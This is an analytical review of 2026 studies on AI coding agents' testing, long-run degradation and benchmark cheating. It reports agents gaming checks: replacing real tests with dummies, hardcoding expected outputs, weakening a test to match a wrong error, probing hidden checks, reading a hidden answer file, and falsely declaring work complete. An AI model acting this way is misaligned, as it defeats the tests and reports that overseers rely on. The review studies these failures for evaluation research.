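A project's existing tests may not run the code that an agent adds. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) found that 49.6% of agents' pull requests that changed the program also changed its tests. They then ran the existing tests, without the agents' test changes, on 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones. These tests executed 61.5% of the agents' changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they executed none of the changed lines.

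Tests failed to execute 58.4% of the `import` statements that agents added, which helps to explain the low Python figure. Python normally runs these statements as soon as it loads a file, so a missed one usually means that no test loaded the file. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from whole files that the tests never touched, rather than from rare cases inside tested files. Some of these files may have been scripts that nobody intended to test. Parts of some test suites may also not have run properly in the environments that the researchers rebuilt.

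The agents' own tests helped in a minority of cases:

| Pull requests with code and test changes | Java (64) | Python (605) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines executed by existing tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Changed lines executed once the agent's test changes were included | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which coverage improved | 35.9% | 22.5% |

Many of the Java pull requests could not gain coverage because existing tests already executed every changed line. This was true of only 8% of the Python pull requests that gained no coverage. In another 74.8% of them, the new tests executed none of the changed lines that existing tests had missed.

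Tests covered error handling poorly in both languages, missing 81.0% of the added lines in constructs that catch errors in Python and 86.0% in Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. This code runs only when something goes wrong, so a test has to cause the failure deliberately.

Dipongkor and colleagues did not analyse human pull requests, so these figures don't show whether agents test their changes less thoroughly than people do. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks the result, and the shop's `test_runs` doesn't check it.

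### What test files cannot show

A test file does not reveal whether its expected values are correct. The assertion `assert fee(1999) == 99` looks strict but is wrong, and running it on the shop's faulty program would not expose the mistake.

It is just as hard to establish whether an agent or a person wrote a test. Hora and Robbes identified agents' commits by looking for agents' names in the author and co-author fields. They checked 500 of the commits they had attributed to agents and found every attribution correct. But a developer can paste in an agent's work without crediting it, and they would count that commit as human. Such errors would usually make agent and human commits look more alike than they are. Jhanglani and colleagues also note that people may have reviewed or edited the agents' pull requests before merging them, so a good test may be partly the work of a human reviewer.

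Codex produced 5,209 of the 7,191 Python pull requests in the dataset that Dipongkor and colleagues sampled, so their Python results mainly describe one product. Developers may also give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves, which could cause a difference in test quality between the two.

### Whether writing tests helps an agent fix bugs

Even a well-made test may not help the agent that wrote it. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests*, Chen, Peng and colleagues examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote a test file but solved more tasks than MiniMax M2. However, comparing models can't settle whether tests help, because a stronger model may need them less.

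Chen, Peng and colleagues got better evidence by changing the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage test writing and rerunning them on the same 500 tasks. The models wrote more or fewer tests as instructed, but their solve rates did not change significantly.

A small benefit could still have gone unnoticed. Suppose that repeating a run changes the outcome on 75 of 500 tasks, with gains and losses equally likely. Chance alone could move the solve rate by about three percentage points in either direction, enough to hide a real improvement of one or two points.

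The result may also be due to the agents using their test files more to print values than to assert them. An agent can get the same information by running a short command without creating a file, so discouraging test files need not stop it from checking its work. Memorization may also have contributed. OpenAI found that models could reproduce some SWE-bench fixes, and a test adds little when the model can already reproduce the fix.

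The results from *TDD-Agent* conflict with this less than they seem to. On short contest problems, Yu and colleagues found that asking for tests before the code raised the pass rate by only 0.6 to 1.7 points over the same prompt without that request. The gains were larger on the repository tasks, where the agent also ran its tests and repeatedly revised both the tests and the code. GPT-5-mini was also set to minimal reasoning, so writing tests may have made it work through requirements that a stronger model would have taken into account anyway.

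Agents' tests may still be useful after the patch is submitted. Chen, Peng and colleagues measured whether one patch passed the hidden tests when the agent submitted it, but developers also keep tests to catch mistakes in later changes. If an agent fixes the shop's rounding and adds `test_exact`, the test may contribute nothing to the fix, but it will fail if someone later removes the `+ 50` while tidying the code. Measuring that benefit would require following the project through later changes and counting the faults that the agent's tests caught.

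The study also analysed only the last version of each test file, so it cannot show whether an agent weakened a test during a run. Pasternak and colleagues give an example of this from a Python library for river networks. Codex first wrote a test that expected a `ValueError`, which the library's code is meant to raise when certain inputs are missing. When Codex ran the test, the code instead failed later with a `TypeError` because it tried to subtract one missing value from another. Codex then changed the test to expect the `TypeError`, and the whole suite passed.

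The final file contains a strict check for a specific error. Only the record of the run shows that this check originally required the right error and that the agent changed the test after it failed.

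## Checking and cheating in very long runs

Records of many long runs might show whether agents check less or cheat more as a session goes on, but the longest runs are often on hard tasks.

*SWE-Marathon*, from June 2026, covers 1,300 runs on 20 large tasks, such as writing a C compiler or building a copy of the chat service Slack. Its developers estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours per task. Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task five times. Each run had a time limit of between 2 and 10 hours, which the agents did not know about. Most tasks came with visible tests, but hidden checks decided the score. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs.

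The average run used 27.2 million tokens, but the median was only 7.6 million, because a few runs used far more tokens than the rest. These totals count the context again every time the scaffold calls the model, so a high total can come from many calls rather than a full context window. If an agent makes 200 calls and each sends 100,000 tokens, the run uses 20 million tokens, although the agent never has more than 100,000 in its context.

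### Attempts to cheat

A language model read the record of each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. In 13.8% of runs, the score was at least 0.3, which meant that the agent had taken some exploit-like action, such as probing the hidden checks or drafting a way around them. In 10.2% of runs, the score was at least 0.85, which meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. None of these 132 submissions earned a reward.

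| Model | Runs | Exploit-like action | Submitted a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0% |

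GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 52 of the 57 runs in which it took an exploit-like action, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one of the nine such runs it had. The rates are lower bounds because the judge could miss an exploit that left no trace, such as code fitted to the visible tests. Some undetected cheating may also have earned credit on the hidden checks.

In the published cases, each agent turned away from a demanding part of its task and took a shortcut, but at very different points in the run. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working on a rewrite of Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, decided after about 25 steps that honest work was not feasible and arranged for dummy tests to replace the real ones. GPT-5.5 gave up on part of its C compiler at around step 513 and began to produce the outputs that the visible tests expected. Gemini 3.5 Flash did a lot of honest work on an interpreter before planning,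 at step 1,505, a checker that would reject exactly the programs the tests expected it to reject.

Runs with attempted exploits also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, so cheating was not confined to the longest sessions. But a shortcut saves work, so this comparison can't show whether a longer session makes an agent more likely to take one.

### When exploits occur

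*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) timed exploits on a scale from 0 (the start of a run) to 1 (the end). The median first attempt came at 0.60 and the median first successful action at 0.76. The second median excludes exploits that never succeeded, so the difference between the two is not a typical delay between attempt and success.

If agents were equally likely to make a first exploit attempt at every step of a run of fixed length, the median would fall at the midpoint or slightly earlier. The observed median is a little later, at 0.60. But an agent whose exploit has worked has little left to do, so the run may end soon afterwards. The exploit would then fall late on the scale even if it happened after only a few minutes. Six minutes into a ten-minute run and six hours into a ten-hour run are also the same point on this scale.

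Zheng and colleagues chose 456 runs from more than 31,000 on three public benchmarks. They kept only runs with complete records, and 69% of these contained reward hacking. This percentage does not estimate how often agents cheat, because the benchmarks were sampled unevenly. The automated checks that Terminal-Bench 3's maintainers run on its tasks supplied 383 of the selected runs, while the other two benchmarks supplied only 73, despite accounting for over 31,000 of the original runs. The collection also mixes spontaneous exploits with elicited ones, in which someone had assigned the agent to look for weaknesses. An agent with that assignment has no reason to begin with honest work, so the mix makes the timing of exploits harder to interpret.

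### Whether one hack leads to another

An agent that has cheated once may be more likely to cheat again. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested this with Wordle, a word-guessing game, rather than with code. The researchers hid the answer in a file on a simulated file system that the agent could browse, and the software recorded a hack whenever the agent opened that file. Each run had ten games, and the agent remembered all the earlier ones. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 20 runs each. Two other models never hacked in this setting, so the researchers left them out.

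The agents often played several games before their first hack, but after it they almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive". That word suggests that the first hack changes the agent's behaviour, but there are at least three possible explanations:

- **Imitation:** The agent sees in its history that it opened the file before and continues the pattern.
- **Discovery:** Finding the file takes some exploring. Once the agent knows where it is, opening it again takes almost no effort.
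- **Differences between runs:** Some runs may be prone to hacking from the start. Suppose that half of all runs hack in 90% of games and the other half in 10%. The overall rate is 50%, but after a game with a hack, the chance of a hack in the next game is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, even though no hack influences another.

Differences between runs can't be the whole explanation, because runs prone to hacking from the start would mostly hack in the first game. Discovery explains both the delay before the first hack and the repetition after it. Imitation could add to the repetition, but it can't explain the first hack. Moving the file after the first hack would help separate discovery from imitation. If the agent had only been using what it knew, it should take about as long to hack again as it did the first time, whereas an agent that imitates itself should start searching at once.

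In a separate experiment with single games, Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more on harder puzzles. Zhong and colleagues had found the opposite on coding tasks, where a shortcut may require some understanding of the code. The hidden file in Roth and colleagues' experiment is just as easy to find when the puzzle is hard.

### Why hard runs last longer and fail more

In *SWE-Marathon*, runs with long streaks of identical tool calls tended to fail. With Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% in runs with the shortest streaks to 3.2% in those with the longest. With Gemini CLI it fell from 10.7% to zero, and with Kimi's own scaffold from 10.3% to zero. Two other scaffolds did not show a steady decline. In one run, the agent made the same call 877 times in a row.

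The benchmark's developers take this as evidence that behaviour degrades inside a long context. The agent may also repeat itself because it is stuck, in which case the difficulty of the task causes both the streak and the failure. About 32% of the calls made through Terminus 2, an open-source scaffold, and 4% of those made through Claude Code were the same as an earlier call in the run. Not every repeated call is wasteful, since a careful agent that runs the same test command after every edit would add to that count.

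Difficulty alone can make the hourly success rate decline. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finishing an easy task in any given hour and a 10% chance of finishing a hard one, and that it works equally carefully throughout. If it starts 100 runs of each kind, 60 of the 200 runs (30%) finish in the first hour. After three hours, about 12 easy runs and 73 hard ones are still going, and only about 16% of these finish in the fourth hour. The success rate has nearly halved because most of the easy runs have already finished. SpecBench's larger gaps in later search steps need similar caution.

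Comparing runs of the same task removes only part of this problem, because one run may start from a sound design and another from a bad one. SWE-Marathon ranked the runs of each task by token use and combined the rankings. The fifth of runs with the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth with the most passed 8.3%. With about 260 runs in each group, chance could easily explain the three-point difference. The scaffold also affects the ranking, since GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens with Terminus 2 and 4.8 million with Codex.

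The difference is starker for compaction. Of the Terminus 2 runs that received a score, none of the 71 with a summarised history passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. If each summarised run had independently had an 8.9% chance of passing, the probability of all 71 failing would have been about 0.13% (0.911⁷¹), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the scaffold summarises a run only when its history has grown long, and struggling agents produce long histories. Three of the seven models used with Terminus 2 also had context windows of about 200,000 to 260,000 tokens, while the other four had a million. Those three would need compaction much sooner, so if they were also weaker programmers, compaction would be associated with failure even if it did no harm.

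### What the failed runs show about checking

To find out why agents failed, SWE-Marathon's developers had GPT-5.5 read the records of 746 failed runs on half of the tasks. They set aside 220 in which the infrastructure had crashed or the evidence was unclear, and sorted the other 526 by main cause:

| Main cause | Share of 526 failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
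| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

GPT-5.5 also flagged some weakness in the agent's own checking in 524 of the 526 failures. Almost any failed submission would qualify, because either the agent's tests missed the defect or the agent submitted despite a warning, so the count is not strong evidence of careless checking. The analysis did not cover successful runs, which may have had many of the same weaknesses. Because nearly every failure was flagged, the flag also can't be used to tell whether checking got worse as runs went on.

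Individual records are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7, working on the C compiler, saw that 778 of 780 visible tests passed and submitted the program as final despite knowing about the two failures. In another run, on an interpreter, the same model wrote its own test loop and saw 34,212 passes and no failures. This gave it false confidence, because the official tests included invalid programs that the interpreter was supposed to reject, and the agent's loop silently accepted them.

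### Building on an undetected failure

A long project can also go wrong when every session is short. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, took 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 Python projects and turned each change into a written request. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had produced so far. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agent did not see the results. Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

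The experiment had five settings:

- **Autonomous:** The agent works through all 20 requests and never learns whether any of them passed.
- **Agent code and human code:** A request starts from code that has passed the hidden tests for all earlier requests. Either the agent or the project's developers wrote that code.
- **Silent continuation:** A request starts from code that has just failed, as if it had passed.
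- **Verified:** After a failure, a message tells the agent that verification failed, and the agent gets one chance to repair its work before the next request.
- **Review:** A model accepts or rejects a finished change without knowing who wrote it.

Agents completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time, but the project passed every hidden test at the end of only 51% of chains. In 39% of chains, every request passed at its own step and no later request broke an earlier test. Most of this drop would occur even if agents never got worse, because an agent that succeeds on 95% of independent requests gets through 20 without a failure 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. The final 51% is higher because agents fixed some failures before the last request.

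The other settings show how a missed failure affects later work. Agents did almost as well on their own verified code as on the developers' code, with an average difference of one percentage point. When the previous request had failed unnoticed, the next one failed 18 points more often, nearly three times the usual rate. Some of those next requests were harder, so Cuadron and Gupta had agents try the same requests on the developers' code, where they failed 9 to 19 points less often than on the broken code.

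The next table groups requests by the number of earlier ones that were still failing. It gives the share of new requests that passed for five of the ten models:

| Model | No earlier failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
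| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

Across all ten models, a single earlier failure lowered the pass rate by about 3 to 8 points. This is much less than 18 points, perhaps because the failed request could be far back in the chain and have little to do with the new one.

A new request can also fail because of an earlier bug, even if the agent handles the request well. Suppose the shop's agent leaves in place a function that wrongly rounds fees down, and is then asked for a monthly statement that adds up the fees. The agent may write the statement correctly, but the total will be wrong because it relies on that function. Such a failure does not mean that the agent has become less careful.

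The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of an undetected failure. Reviewing did not help much either, since models judged finished work correctly only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of wrong changes, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones. GPT-5 judged short contest programs well in EvilGenie, but its task was to detect cheating, not to find honest mistakes in a larger project.

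An outside message saying only that verification had failed helped more. Agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests during the next request with this message, and 8% to 30% without any word of the failure. A restart without the message did not help. When a message followed every failed request, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke more tests that had been passing. In a further experiment with two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the message that didn't name them.

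Every request began in a new conversation, so the agents had no long history to distract them and no earlier shortcuts of their own to imitate. The results therefore show that a long project can deteriorate even without the effects of a long context. Some failures may also be due to the requests, which language models wrote from the hidden tests. Two models tried the requests in advance and solved 78% between them, and the researchers rewrote the rest or kept them as hard but fair. All ten models failed to complete the same 16% of the chains on the first attempt, possibly because those chains contain very hard or unclear requests.

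### What developers have seen

Developers who run agents for hours have published accounts of what went wrong. These accounts describe individual cases and lack the comparison groups needed to measure a rate, but they include behaviour that benchmarks rarely isolate.

The clearest account of an agent hurrying comes from an engineer at Anthropic, who reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, began to wrap up its work as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Compaction did not stop this, but starting a new agent with a written handover did. The behaviour had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the restarts "dead weight" with that model.

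This supports the idea that an agent can rush when it believes it is running out of room, but also shows that the tendency can disappear from one model to the next. The engineer does not report whether Sonnet 4.5 ran fewer tests as it hurried. SWE-Marathon can't show this either, because its agents did not know their time limits.

The engineer also found that agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 worked alone on a program for making video games. The result looked finished, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The engineer then had three agents plan, write and test the same program. The testing agent clicked through the running program as a user would, and the finished game worked. This version cost more than 20 times as much. It also started from a much more detailed plan, so the improvement can't all be attributed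 to the testing agent.

In early runs, the testing agent found real bugs but concluded that they did not matter and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed unusual cases. The engineer read its logs and rewrote its instructions several times before its judgements became reasonable, and even then it missed bugs in deeply nested features. With Claude Opus 4.6, tasks that the model could do reliably alone no longer needed a separate testing agent, but harder tasks still benefited from one.

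Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes an earlier arrangement in which one agent set up a project and others continued it in separate sessions. A third-party summary, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists two checking failures. Agents marked features as complete without testing them end to end, and agents in later sessions saw the existing progress and declared the whole project finished. A new session starts without a long history, so a full context window can't explain why an agent would stop early in one.

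According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, the setup agent also created a file that listed the project's features and recorded whether each one passed its tests. A new session could then see what was left to do without relying on its impression of the code. But if an agent marks a feature as passing without testing it properly, the next session gets the same false assurance that misled agents in Cuadron and Gupta's chains.

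## Separating context length from task length and difficulty

No published study appears to have measured how the strength of an agent's own tests changes during one long session while the task stays the same. Researchers could copy a session after one, four and eight hours and ask each copy to write tests for the shop's fee function. If the later copies' tests consistently had lower mutation scores, the session's history would have to be the cause, because the function and the model would be the same.

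No study has shown directly whether agents check their work less well as a session grows. The closest measurements are in *TDD-Agent*, where tests for a single function generally got stronger over up to ten rounds. But a prompt included a request for stronger tests, and ten rounds on one function is much shorter than a day's work on a large project. The indirect evidence comes from studies that vary the number of steps, the amount of text or the state of the code. Most of them measure whether the finished work is correct, not how well the agent checked it.

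### More steps or more text

A longer task usually means both more steps and more text. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the two with simple exercises that involve no programming, such as keeping account balances through a series of transactions or applying a series of edits to a short string. Each exercise had between 2 and 32 steps, and the agent received the same steps in three ways:

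- **Natural:** one step per message, with the whole history in view.
- **Compressed:** one step per message, with only the recent history and a record of the current state.
- **Padded:** all the steps in a single message. Despite the name, the purpose is to remove the back-and-forth, not to add irrelevant text.

Mittal measured how much the odds of success fell each time the number of steps doubled. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the odds per doubling, so a slope of −0.69 means that each doubling roughly halves the odds.

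| Version | Slope per doubling of steps | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.44 | 0.64 |
| Compressed | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Padded | −0.40 | 0.67 |

For example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks with two steps would succeed about 41% of the time with 32 steps at the natural slope, and about 20% at the compressed slope. The padded slope was statistically indistinguishable from the natural one, although agents started from a lower success rate in the padded version.

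Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline, because shortening the context made the decline steeper. But the compressed version also removed information. If the record of the current state was incomplete or wrong, the agent could not correct it from the earlier messages, and this loss could have outweighed any benefit of a shorter context. A cleaner test would keep the steps the same and add irrelevant text. Thirty-two short instructions also use far fewer tokens than the 100,000 or more that a coding agent may have in its context, so the experiment is weak evidence about contexts of that size.

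As with the 20 requests in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, this decline can occur without the agent becoming less careful. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and exercise, the curve that fitted better than two alternatives was one in which every step has the same chance of success *r*, so that *H* steps all succeed with probability *r*^*H*. Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. An agent that stayed equally careful could still show this drop, because one wrong balance makes later balances wrong even if the agent does every later calculation correctly.

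The paper's projections for other benchmarks are unreliable. It gives the average *r* as 0.61 and predicts 42% success on tasks with eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

A fourth exercise was closer to agent work because the models had to follow a hidden chain by making their own tool calls. Seven of the nine models solved every two-step chain, but none solved more than a third of the 16-step chains. Mittal reports this exercise only with the natural history, so it cannot separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more text. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by 2026 standards.

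In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with recent models and real programming. They removed features from 26 web applications and had agents restore them. Agents could use a complete copy of the application in a browser but could not read its source code. The smallest tasks involved restoring one feature, and the largest involved restoring eight that depended on one another, such as creating a project board, adding a card to it and moving the card. A task counted as solved only if a recorded series of user actions worked from beginning to end.

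GPT-6 Astra solved all the tasks with one missing feature and 64% of those with eight. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 96% to 32%, and the average for nine models fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. If eight independent repairs each succeeded 83.4% of the time, all eight would succeed about 23% of the time, which matches the average. But the strongest models did worse than this calculation predicts. At 96% per feature, Claude Opus 5 would solve 72% of the eight-feature tasks, more than twice its actual rate. Combining dependent features therefore seems harder than restoring each one separately.

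Larger tasks also had longer prompts, with the median rising from 47,500 tokens per step to 107,500. To see whether this explained the decline, Kim, Kim and colleagues grouped the runs by average prompt size. The table gives the success rate for five of the eight task sizes:

| Average prompt per step | 1 feature | 2 features | 4 features | 6 features | 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 77.1% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 24.2% |
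| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0% | 58.9% | 39.5% | 30.1% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5% | 68.8% | 33.3% | 25.4% | 23.1% |

In every row, success falls sharply as the number of features rises, so context length cannot account for most of the decline. Prompt length still seems to matter for runs with four or six features, which did worse when their prompts were longer. Part of the reason may be that difficult tasks make agents read more. Among runs on the same task, those with longer prompts did slightly better (a correlation of +0.11).

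That last result does not prove that long prompts are harmless, because prompt sizes were not assigned experimentally. The runs on each task came from nine different models, and better models may read more. GPT-6 Astra had by far the highest success rate and spent 191 steps per run inspecting the applications, compared with 107 for the next most active model. If better models do read more, their greater ability could hide some harm from the extra text.

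### How much agents check on larger tasks

In the same experiment, agents checked each feature less often when they had more features to restore. They inspected their own version of the application in an average of 27.7 steps when one feature was missing and 6.8 steps per feature when eight were missing, so total inspections roughly doubled.

This may be partly efficient, because one pass through the application can test several features. For example, to check that a user can move a card, an agent first has to create the board and the card. The counts also cover whole runs, so they cannot show whether agents checked less often near the end.

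Kim, Kim and colleagues also had three models rebuild whole applications from almost nothing. GPT-6 Astra, one of the three, classified 977 features that did not work. It attributed 59.2% of these failures to agents never looking at the feature in the working copy. In the four failures the paper illustrates, the agent had tested its application but had not repeated the failing sequence of actions after its last relevant edit. In one, dragging a card left the cards in the wrong order.

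Agents can also stop checking too soon in short sessions. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), agents rebuilt command-line programs. They had the documentation and a compiled copy of the original, so they could run the original and their own version on the same input and compare the results. On 16 hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after an average of 32 minutes of the four hours allowed, and passed 56.4% of the hidden tests.

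The researchers read 17 of these runs and found that the agent had stopped right after a check passed in every one. On one task, a database tool, its tests never connected to a database. They then tried adding an instruction to explore the original program thoroughly before writing any code and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing:

| Model | Average run without the instruction | Comparisons with the original program, without and with the instruction | Hidden tests passed without the instruction | Change with the instruction |
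|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 minutes | 15.3 → 23.5 | 56.4% | +6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19 minutes | 7 → 8 | 55.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 67 minutes | 19 → 10 | 73.5% | −1.5 points |

The instruction helped GPT-5.6 Sol on average, but the median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for much of the improvement. The instruction also made the runs longer, and the extra time may have helped as much as the extra checks. GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer without the instruction. With the instruction, it made about half as many comparisons but scored almost as well.

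Lyu and colleagues caution that run time and the number of comparisons do not show which parts of a program the checks cover. An agent can test the same part repeatedly and miss a fault elsewhere. In longer runs with several agents working together, the researchers traced 15 breakages to edits in code that every input passes through. In 14 of these cases, the agent tested its program after the edit but never used an input that the edit had broken. One such edit made a compiler reject text followed by a line break, which every program with an import statement contains. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs.

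Larger programs can make good tests harder to write. In *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents were told where a bug had been planted in a Java project and had to write a test that exposed it. The best combination, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of cases on average, and success fell as the "execution context" got longer. The paper uses this term for the set of functions that run when the original test exercises the buggy code, which ranged from 1 to 150 functions, and not for the length of the agent's conversation. The result suggests that bugs are harder to expose when many other functions are involved, which could make an agent's tests weaker late in a growing project even if it works just as carefully.

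### Runs that are long because they are failing

As in SWE-Marathon, a run may be long because the agent is already in trouble. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, examined 914 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited the right functions but submitted an incorrect fix. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and several versions of Qwen3, all from 2025. The researchers compared each agent's edits with the human fix and identified two ways of losing track:

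- In 29.1% of the failures, the agent edited the right file at least three times without converging on the fix. They call this confused thrashing.
- In 10.6%, the agent wrote something close to the human fix and later overwrote or spoiled it.

Thrashing made up 10.5% of the failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest, and its rank correlation with run length was 0.34. Spoiled fixes made up 10% to 11% of the failures in every quarter, with a rank correlation of 0.001.

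The rise in thrashing does not show that length causes it. The definition of thrashing requires at least three edits, which take time, and Kim, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents probably ran longer because they were thrashing.

The flat rate of spoiled fixes is more informative, because it would probably rise with run length if long contexts made agents forget what they have done. But the rate is a share of failures, not of all runs. If 20% of short runs and 60% of long runs failed, and spoiled fixes made up 10% of the failures in both groups, they would occur in 2% of short runs and 6% of long ones. The paper's claim that longer runs do not raise the probability of spoiling a fix therefore applies only among the failures it studied.

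In five cases, the agent had written exactly the human fix, which passed all the hidden tests when the researchers submitted it. In one of these, Qwen3-32B fixed a Django bug at turn 34. Fourteen turns later it made the same change again, but replaced a larger block of code and deleted a line the program needed.

The researchers suggest saving any edit that passes the tests, so that a later mistake can't destroy it. This would have recovered all five fixes if the agent had been able to run the tests that decide the score. Those tests are normally hidden, so the saved version would be only as reliable as the agent's own tests.

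*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that failed runs by GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek R1 also tended to use more tokens than successful ones. The researchers could not tell whether the extra text confused the models or the failed tasks were harder. Most runs stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, so they were poor tests of long contexts.

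One experiment tested long contexts directly by giving models a single 64,000-token prompt that included every file the human fix had changed, and asking for a finished fix. GPT-5-nano solved none of the 100 tasks, although it had solved 31% when working as an agent. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7%.

The single prompt also removed the agent's tools, which weakens what looks like the strongest evidence that long contexts harm programming. The model could not run the code, read an error or try again. It had to write the fix as a patch with exact line numbers, and many patches failed because the numbers were wrong or the named file did not exist. A coding agent usually changes the file with an editing tool and sees an error if the edit fails. The experiment had no short prompt that asked for a patch in the same format, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the length. Raju and colleagues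 also tested only two small models this way.

### The same code after different histories

Comparing agents that start from identical code but have different histories removes most of these problems. Lyu and colleagues did this with three large programs: a tool for viewing differences between files, a CSS minifier and a compiler for the Solidity language. They took the code that a single agent had written after 8 to 12 hours, when its score was rising only slowly, and continued the work in two ways. In one, the agent resumed its old conversation, which was automatically compacted when the context window was nearly full. In the other, the agent started a new conversation and switched to another new one every three hours.

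The fresh sessions were ahead during the first hour in all six comparisons (three programs, each tested with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol). If neither method had an advantage, this would happen about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). The lead usually disappeared later, and only one comparison ended with a clear difference.

In that comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol was working on the tool for viewing differences. The resumed agent spent its first hour checking only syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes. Six hours later, it passed the same hidden tests as before. The fresh agents read the notes and the manual, tried a range of options and inputs, and were passing 10 to 20 more hidden tests within half an hour.

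This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a long session can narrow an agent's checking, but it is a single case, and the researchers measured progress on hidden tests rather than the quality of the agent's own tests. Clearing the conversation also removes several things at once, including old test output, earlier mistakes, the compaction summary and the agent's plans, so the comparison can't show which of them held the resumed agent back.

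Continuing an old session can still be worthwhile. On one database task, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after an hour with 81.7% of the hidden tests passing. In a run that the researchers extended to four hours, it reached 91.1%.

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, separated the effect of an agent's conversation from that of the code it leaves behind. They collected 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all with three bugs each, and had seven models fix them in order under three conditions:

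- Human developers' fixes for the earlier bugs were already in place, and the agent began a new conversation for each bug.
- The agent worked on the code left by its own earlier fixes, but still began a new conversation for each bug.
- The agent worked on its own earlier fixes and kept the conversation from one bug to the next.

They also tried three ways of handling the history within a conversation. The agent kept all of it, replaced older messages with a summary after 50,000 tokens, or passed the reading and editing of files to subagents, which are separate agents that report back to it. The table gives the share of bugs fixed, averaged over the seven models:

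| Handling of the history | Human earlier fixes | Own fixes, new conversation | Own fixes, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 61.3% | 40.8% | 39.5% |
| Summaries | 62.4% | 37.6% | 38.6% |
| Subagents | 53.2% | 31.2% | 32.7% |

Agents scored more than 20 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier fixes. Keeping the old conversation as well changed scores by less than two points in either direction, except for GPT-5.5, which averaged 46.8% with the conversation and 42.2% without it.

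The later bugs were not inherently harder. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60%, 68% and 72% of the first, second and third bugs when humans had written the earlier fixes, but 60%, 38% and 24% when it had written them itself. These figures fit Cuadron and Gupta's finding that an undetected failure makes the next request more likely to fail. Jin and colleagues found that the earlier fixes more often left out a change that a later bug depended on than changed too much.

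However, some of the difference may come from tests. When the researchers put the human fixes in place, they also added the human tests for the earlier bugs. The agent could run these tests to avoid breaking earlier work, which it could not do when the repository contained only its own fixes.

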